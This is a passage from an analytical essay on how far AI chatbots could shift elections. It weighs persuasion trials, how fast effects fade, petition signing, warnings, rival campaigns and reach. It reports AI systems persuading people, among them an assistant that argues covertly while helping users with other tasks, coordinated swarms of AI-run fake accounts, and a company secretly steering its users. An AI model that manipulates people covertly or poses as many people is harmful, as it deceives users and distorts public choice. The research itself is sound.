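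The AI systems mostly took Wedgewood's figures from sites that collect polls, whose editors had already been fooled, and never cited Wedgewood's own website. *The New York Times* had also included Wedgewood in its polling data. The AI systems were therefore no easier to fool than the professionals, but they passed the figures on to people who would never have looked at a table of polls and so had less chance to notice that one pollster was unknown.

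The 869 answers were replies to the group's own questions and make up 0.6% of the roughly 152,000 it collected. Nobody knows how many voters saw such an answer or whether it affected their vote.

Accidental errors in AI answers are a useful baseline for judging deliberate ones. In research that Bode and Groome describe, AI answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, and were accurate less often in Spanish than in English. Someone given the wrong date for an election may miss it, whatever they think of the candidates.

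### Fake accounts and false majorities

People also take cues from what others seem to think. When the Music Lab researchers showed visitors a false ranking of songs, many unpopular songs became more popular. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a more recent field experiment, placed real users' supportive or opposing comments beneath a Facebook post. Just one or two comments changed how other people engaged with the post, most of all in conservative areas. However, people can engage with a post without agreeing with it. The experiment also used Meta's own testing system, which may show different versions to different kinds of people.

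In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues fear that AI could create such cues on a huge scale. The 22 researchers include Rand, who also ran chatbot trials. They describe "swarms" of AI-run accounts that keep consistent identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to people's reactions with little human help. By posting in many communities at once, a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. The researchers call the harms they describe "conditional claims that may materialize" and say that platforms' rules and a return to trusted news sources could reduce them.

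The article is a forecast, and the best-measured operation of the past had little visible effect. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans to their answers in repeated surveys. They estimate that posts from the Russian accounts could have reached at least 32 million American users. This number sounds alarming, but exposure was very uneven:

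- One percent of users received 70% of the exposures, and ten percent received 98%.
- In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.
- Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, although most of them presumably already supported Trump.

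Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes. Their study was not an experiment, so it can't rule out a small effect, and it covered only Twitter. It also counted posts as exposure if they appeared in a user's feed, even if the user didn't read them. The operation may have had other aims, such as spreading distrust, which the surveys would not fully measure.

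Schroeder and colleagues argue that the cost and slowness of human staff limited the Russian operation, and that AI would remove those limits. But cheaper and faster posting alone would not have helped much, because the median user saw no posts from the Russian accounts in the last month of the campaign. If the same accounts had posted ten times as much to the same audience, the few people who already saw their posts would have seen many more, and the median user would still have seen none. To reach more people, a swarm of AI accounts would have to gain followers in communities that the Russian accounts never reached, without the platforms detecting it.

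The article also assumes that people adjust their opinions to their peers' more than to evidence. The song and comment experiments give this some support, but chatbots in the Canadian and Polish trials lost more than half their effect when they could not use facts. Whether peers or evidence matter more probably depends on the question. An apparent majority should have the most influence on new issues, as in the experiments where Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides depending on who happened to answer first. A few thousand invented neighbours should have less influence on opinions that people have held for years, such as those about abortion or a well-known president.

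## From a measured effect to a change in the electorate

A conversation that changes someone's answer in a survey affects an election only if the change lasts until polling day, that person acts on it, and the other side doesn't win them back. The fifth premise covers all three conditions. Rough figures for each, combined with figures for how many people the chatbot reaches, give an estimate of how much a persuasive chatbot would shift the electorate.

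### How long the effects last

Lin et al. and Hackenburg et al. questioned their participants again four to six weeks after the conversation and found that roughly a quarter to two fifths of the effect remained.

Ordinary persuasion seems to fade at a similar rate. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper that applied Zaller's two steps to chatbots, reports an experiment on support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy. Others talked to a chatbot that made the same case, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 points to 0.21 in five weeks and the video's fell from 0.35 to 0.20, so each kept a little over half of its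 effect. But the share of people who agreed with the policy was about 13 percentage points higher than in the placebo group at first and about five points higher after five weeks, so by that measure less than two fifths of the effect remained.

The study with the longest follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), also compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which the earlier British trials had not done. Both tried to change people's minds about ten British policies by text. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

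AI persuades better than experts in this setting, apparently by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and it no longer persuaded better than debaters who had trained against it.

In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The AI's remaining effect is notable because people who had only answered carelessly, or wanted to please the researchers, would have had little reason to give the changed answer again months later.

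| Trial | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, secondary experiment | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | College fees for illegal immigrants | 5 weeks | 38% to 57% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | 6 weeks | 26% to 34% |
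| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

If 60% of an effect vanished every month, only 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. The last row therefore suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part stays. However, the figures come from different trials, and the 14% could be anything from 3% to 26%.

Fading effects are a minor problem for a campaign that can hold its conversations in the last week before a vote, but a much bigger one for the strong version of the claim, in which a controller has to keep people believing something for years.

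### What repetition might add

Barnes suggested that an AI could get people to come back before its influence wears off. The result would depend on whether the effects of separate conversations add up. Suppose a chatbot discusses the tram line with the same woman every month. Each conversation moves her 13 points on a 100-point scale, and two of those points last. If the lasting parts add up, she will have moved 24 points after a year, plus whatever remains of the latest conversation's effect. But if each new conversation only reminds her of arguments she had half forgotten, she will drift back a little each month and return to 13 points at the next conversation, never going higher.

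Most of the evidence fits the second possibility better. Chatbots persuade mainly by giving people information, and repeated facts are no longer new. In the stealth experiment, Velez and colleagues saw no sign of an effect building up over eight weeks, though the assistant seldom mentioned basic income, so people had little exposure that could accumulate. Reranking social media feeds for six months also had no larger effect than reranking them for a week did in a different study.

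Fox News is the main counterexample, because its effect may have grown over a decade. A news channel has new stories every day, so its viewers keep hearing new reasons for the same conclusion. A chatbot could do the same by discussing the tram's fares one month and its noise the next, but it would eventually run out of good arguments about a single tram line. It would have many more to make about a political party or an ideology.

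One dataset, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), is suited to studying repeated conversations. In it, 770 Italian adults talked to the same language model once a week for four weeks about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, they reported how much it had changed their opinion. Researchers can use these reports to test whether later conversations have less influence than the first, but there is no comparison group because everyone talked to a chatbot. Keeping people coming back also seems hard, since only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations.

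A better test would give some people one conversation about a policy and others six, a month apart, and then question everyone two months after the final conversation. If the second group's opinions had changed only slightly more than the first's, a controller could not turn small effects into large ones just by repeating the conversations over time.

### From opinion to action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI systems tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The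 conversations about petitions took about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The chatbots that changed people's attitudes most did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine every method raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

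These correlations are very imprecise because they are based on only 15 combinations and eight strategies. The true correlation in the first experiment could be from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate connection is still possible. The result for information is firmer, since information gave no advantage in signatures in either experiment.

The two effects also seem to have occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The chatbots therefore seem to have changed some people's minds and gotten others to act on what they already thought.

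Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure voting, which depends on both what people think and whether they act. Someone who votes at every election only has to decide whom to choose, and switching candidates takes no extra effort, so a change in attitude may carry over fairly directly to their ballot. Turnout is more like signing the petition, because a campaign mostly needs to get people who already agree with it to act. Trials that measure only opinions may therefore underestimate what a chatbot could do for a party with many supporters who often don't vote.

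Signing a petition is easier than voting, though, and participants could do it immediately after the conversation. A vote usually comes days or weeks later, when the reminder may have worn off. In another of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The people it spoke to gave 21 pence more than a control group, while professional canvassers doing the same task raised gifts by about seven pence. When participants had a new chance to donate four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their gifts. A campaign that wanted to raise turnout this way would have to talk to its supporters on polling day, or when they had a postal ballot in front of them.

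The evidence on turnout is less encouraging for such a campaign. Lin and colleagues compared Americans who had talked to their own candidate's chatbot with those who had talked to the opponent's. Among supporters who had been less than certain to vote, those who talked to their own candidate's chatbot rated their likelihood of voting four to five points higher on a 100-point scale. Among those already certain, the difference was less than one point. In Canada, the same comparison showed no reliable effect for either candidate's supporters. Saying that one will vote is easier than voting, so the effect on actual turnout was probably smaller.

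### What a warning does

People are harder to persuade when they distrust the persuader. In the trial by DiGiuseppe and Robison, ChatGPT argued against an economic misconception that each participant held. It changed participants' views 23% less when they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing political party than when they had read no warning. A stronger warning, which added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of participants who gave up the misconception completely fell from 34% without a warning to 22% with the stronger one.

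The participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more than the others and argued back more. Here their resistance worked against them, because the chatbot was defending the view of most economists. Such a warning protects mistaken opinions as well as sound ones, and a party could spread it about any chatbot whose answers it disliked.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a nonpartisan warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning explained in a few sentences that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. The participants then talked to a chatbot instructed to change their view on housing policy in the first experiment and on one of 15 political questions in the second.

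Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, which is an average of the percentage reductions on different topics. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the warning removed about 2.1 points. People who saw no warning moved about 8.4 points on average, so that would be a reduction of a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, so a reduction of between a quarter and a half is a safer reading. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference.

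Other warnings have failed. Pop-ups about microtargeting did not remove its advantage, and people whose writing assistant was biased changed their views even when they knew about the bias. Knowing that the persuader is a machine doesn't seem to help people resist either. In the college fees trial, Chen and colleagues presented half of the chatbots as human, and these persuaded people no better than the ones presented as AI. One explanation is that people resist when they recognise an attempt to change their minds, and that a phrase suggested by a writing assistant in a half-written post doesn't look like one.

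A literacy lesson may also work less well in ordinary life than in the experiments, where people read it moments before the conversation. Nobody has shown that people would still remember it after a month of using the same assistant for everyday tasks. A company that was secretly persuading its users would be unlikely to warn them, although its competitors and journalists might.

### When rivals cancel each other out

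In the trials by Lin and others, each person heard from a chatbot on only one side. No published trial seems to have had two opposing chatbots try to persuade the same people, so what happens when both sides use chatbots is partly guesswork.

In the simplest case, the effects of opposing chatbots cancel out. Suppose that a chatbot for the tram and a chatbot against it each talk to a fifth of the town and move opinion among those people by three points. Each shifts support across the town by 0.6 points, but in opposite directions, so overall support doesn't change. The effects cancel even if the chatbots talk to completely different people, as long as both have the same reach and the same effect, and their effects have faded equally by the day of the vote.

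Timing alone can give one side an advantage. If the tram's supporters hold their conversations a month before the referendum and its opponents hold theirs in the last few days, the supporters may have a third of their effect left and the opponents nearly all of it. The opponents' effect on the vote would then be about three times as large as the supporters'. Both sides would therefore want to go last, though early voting would limit how much either could gain by waiting.

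One side of an issue may also be easier to argue. Chen and colleagues tested seven models and found that chatbots were more persuasive when they argued for a policy than against it. In the basic income experiment, Velez and colleagues found the opposite for open argument, which moved supporters 0.42 standard deviations against a basic income but opponents only 0.22 towards it. Stealth persuasion favoured the supporters' side, with effects of 0.057 towards a basic income and 0.022 against it, probably because favourable remarks were easier to slip in than critical ones. Two equally well-funded campaigns using the same model could therefore get different results, and it would be hard to predict which would benefit.

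If only one side has AI, the other can still offset much of the AI's effect among the people it talks to, since elite debaters achieved about two thirds of that effect. The side without AI would fall behind mainly because it could hold far fewer conversations. A debater needed about a minute and a half to write each reply, while the AI replied in under a second to as many people as wanted to talk.

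Equal access doesn't guarantee equal influence, either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Two parties might pay the same price for a system that argues vigorously for one and cautiously for the other. This would be less of a danger if rival companies had different leanings or if parties could run models on their own computers.

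### Three worked cases

The whole calculation fits in one line:

change in support = (share reached × effect on those reached × share that lasts) − what opponents win back

The table applies it to three invented cases. The effects of 21 points and one point come from the basic income experiment, and the lasting share of one third comes from the American election trial. All three cases assume that opponents win back nothing, which favors the persuader.

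| | Share of voters reached | Effect, in percentage points | Share that lasts | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign's openly persuasive chatbot | 5% | 21 | one third | 0.35 |
| A popular assistant that argues by stealth | 30% | 1 | already counted | 0.3 |
| A monopolist that argues openly | 50% | 21 | one third | 3.5 |

The campaign and the popular assistant achieve nearly the same result. The campaign has a strong effect on a few people, but most of it fades before the vote, while the assistant reaches six times as many people and has very little effect on each of them. Either result could decide a very close election, but an ordinary opinion poll would not detect it because the poll's random error is usually several times larger.

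The one-point effect in the second row is an intent-to-treat effect, so it already accounts for the 40% of users who never saw the assistant mention basic income. If the assistant keeps arguing until polling day, the effect also needs no deduction for fading, because the researchers measured what remained at the end of eight weeks. But the true effect on users could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which would put the change in the electorate between −0.5 and 1.1 points.

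A change in support can change the margin by twice as much. If the tram is losing by 49.8% to 50.2% and 0.35% of voters switch from no to yes, it wins by 50.15% to 49.85%. The margin changes by 0.7 points because each switched vote adds one to yes and takes one from no. A supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home only adds one to yes. Some of the 21 points have this smaller effect on the margin, since Velez and colleagues counted people with a neutral view as voting no, and many of them might not vote at all.

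The inputs concern different topics and come partly from different places. The 21-point figure is for an unfamiliar policy, among voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The one-third figure is for a presidential race on which nearly everybody already had an opinion. Nobody has measured both on the same question in the same population, or followed them through to a vote. The cases are therefore useful for comparing persuaders, but not as forecasts.

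### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its first three inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the result before opponents respond. The most important input is therefore the one that varies most from case to case.

The effect on those reached varies a great deal with the subject. In the American presidential trial, each chatbot moved the vote by perhaps 1.3 points. In the Canadian one, Lin and colleagues found gaps of 8.4 and 9.8 points between the opposing chatbots' audiences, or about 4.5 points for each chatbot. If a third of each effect lasts, the results are as follows:

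| Subject | Effect on those reached | Change if 5% are reached | Change if 50% are reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| American president | 1.3 points | 0.02 points | 0.2 points |
| Canadian federal election | 4.5 points | 0.08 points | 0.75 points |
| Basic income | 21 points | 0.35 points | 3.5 points |

But a persuader can't make a presidential election as obscure as basic income, and the effect varies much less within a subject than between subjects. On college fees, chatbots were no more persuasive than a video in one trial and about one and a half times as persuasive in a later one. AI was also about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters. Warnings might reduce the effect by a quarter to a half. The share of the effect that lasts until the vote can range from about a seventh, if people are persuaded many months before, to nearly all of it, if they are persuaded on the last day,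 but both sides can choose their timing.

Reach differs far more from one persuader to another. Chen and colleagues advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73, or less than 1%, wrote at least two messages. At that rate, the advertisement would produce about 350 conversations in a town of 40,000 adults and, with a lasting effect of five points, 18 extra votes for the tram. Chen and colleagues estimate that if it reached 130 million American adults, it would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or 0.04 points. The 5% reach in the first case is therefore already much higher than this advertisement achieved.

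The monopolist's 50% is more than fifty times the share the advertisement attracted. No plausible improvement in a chatbot's arguments would make up for a difference that large. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that in digital media generally, the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its effect on each of them.

Effects outside surveys may also be much smaller than the formula assumes. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how large the effect of an unskippable YouTube video ad would be, relative to the effect measured in their survey experiment. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. These were guesses about video ads, so they may not apply to a chatbot that people have chosen to talk to. If the 14% figure did apply, the campaign's effect would fall from 0.35 points to about 0.05, and the monopolist's from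 3.5 to about 0.5.

This discount also determines whether a chatbot is cheaper than a video advertisement. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per extra vote and a video advertisement $100. But they reduced the video's effect to 1% of its survey value, the most pessimistic estimate any expert gave, and did not reduce the chatbot's effect. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, a vote won by video would cost about $7. A campaign with a good video would probably do better to buy more airtime for it than to pay people to talk to a chatbot.

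Reach also limits how far opinion can move, however persuasive the chatbot is. Suppose the monopolist wants to raise the share of the public who hold a belief from 30% to 80%, as in the strong version of the claim. If it reaches half the public and converts all of them, that half goes from 30% to 100% while the other half stays at 30%, and the total is 65%. The remaining 15 percentage points would have to come from people hearing the belief from their neighbours, or from the monopolist reaching those who never use its chatbot.
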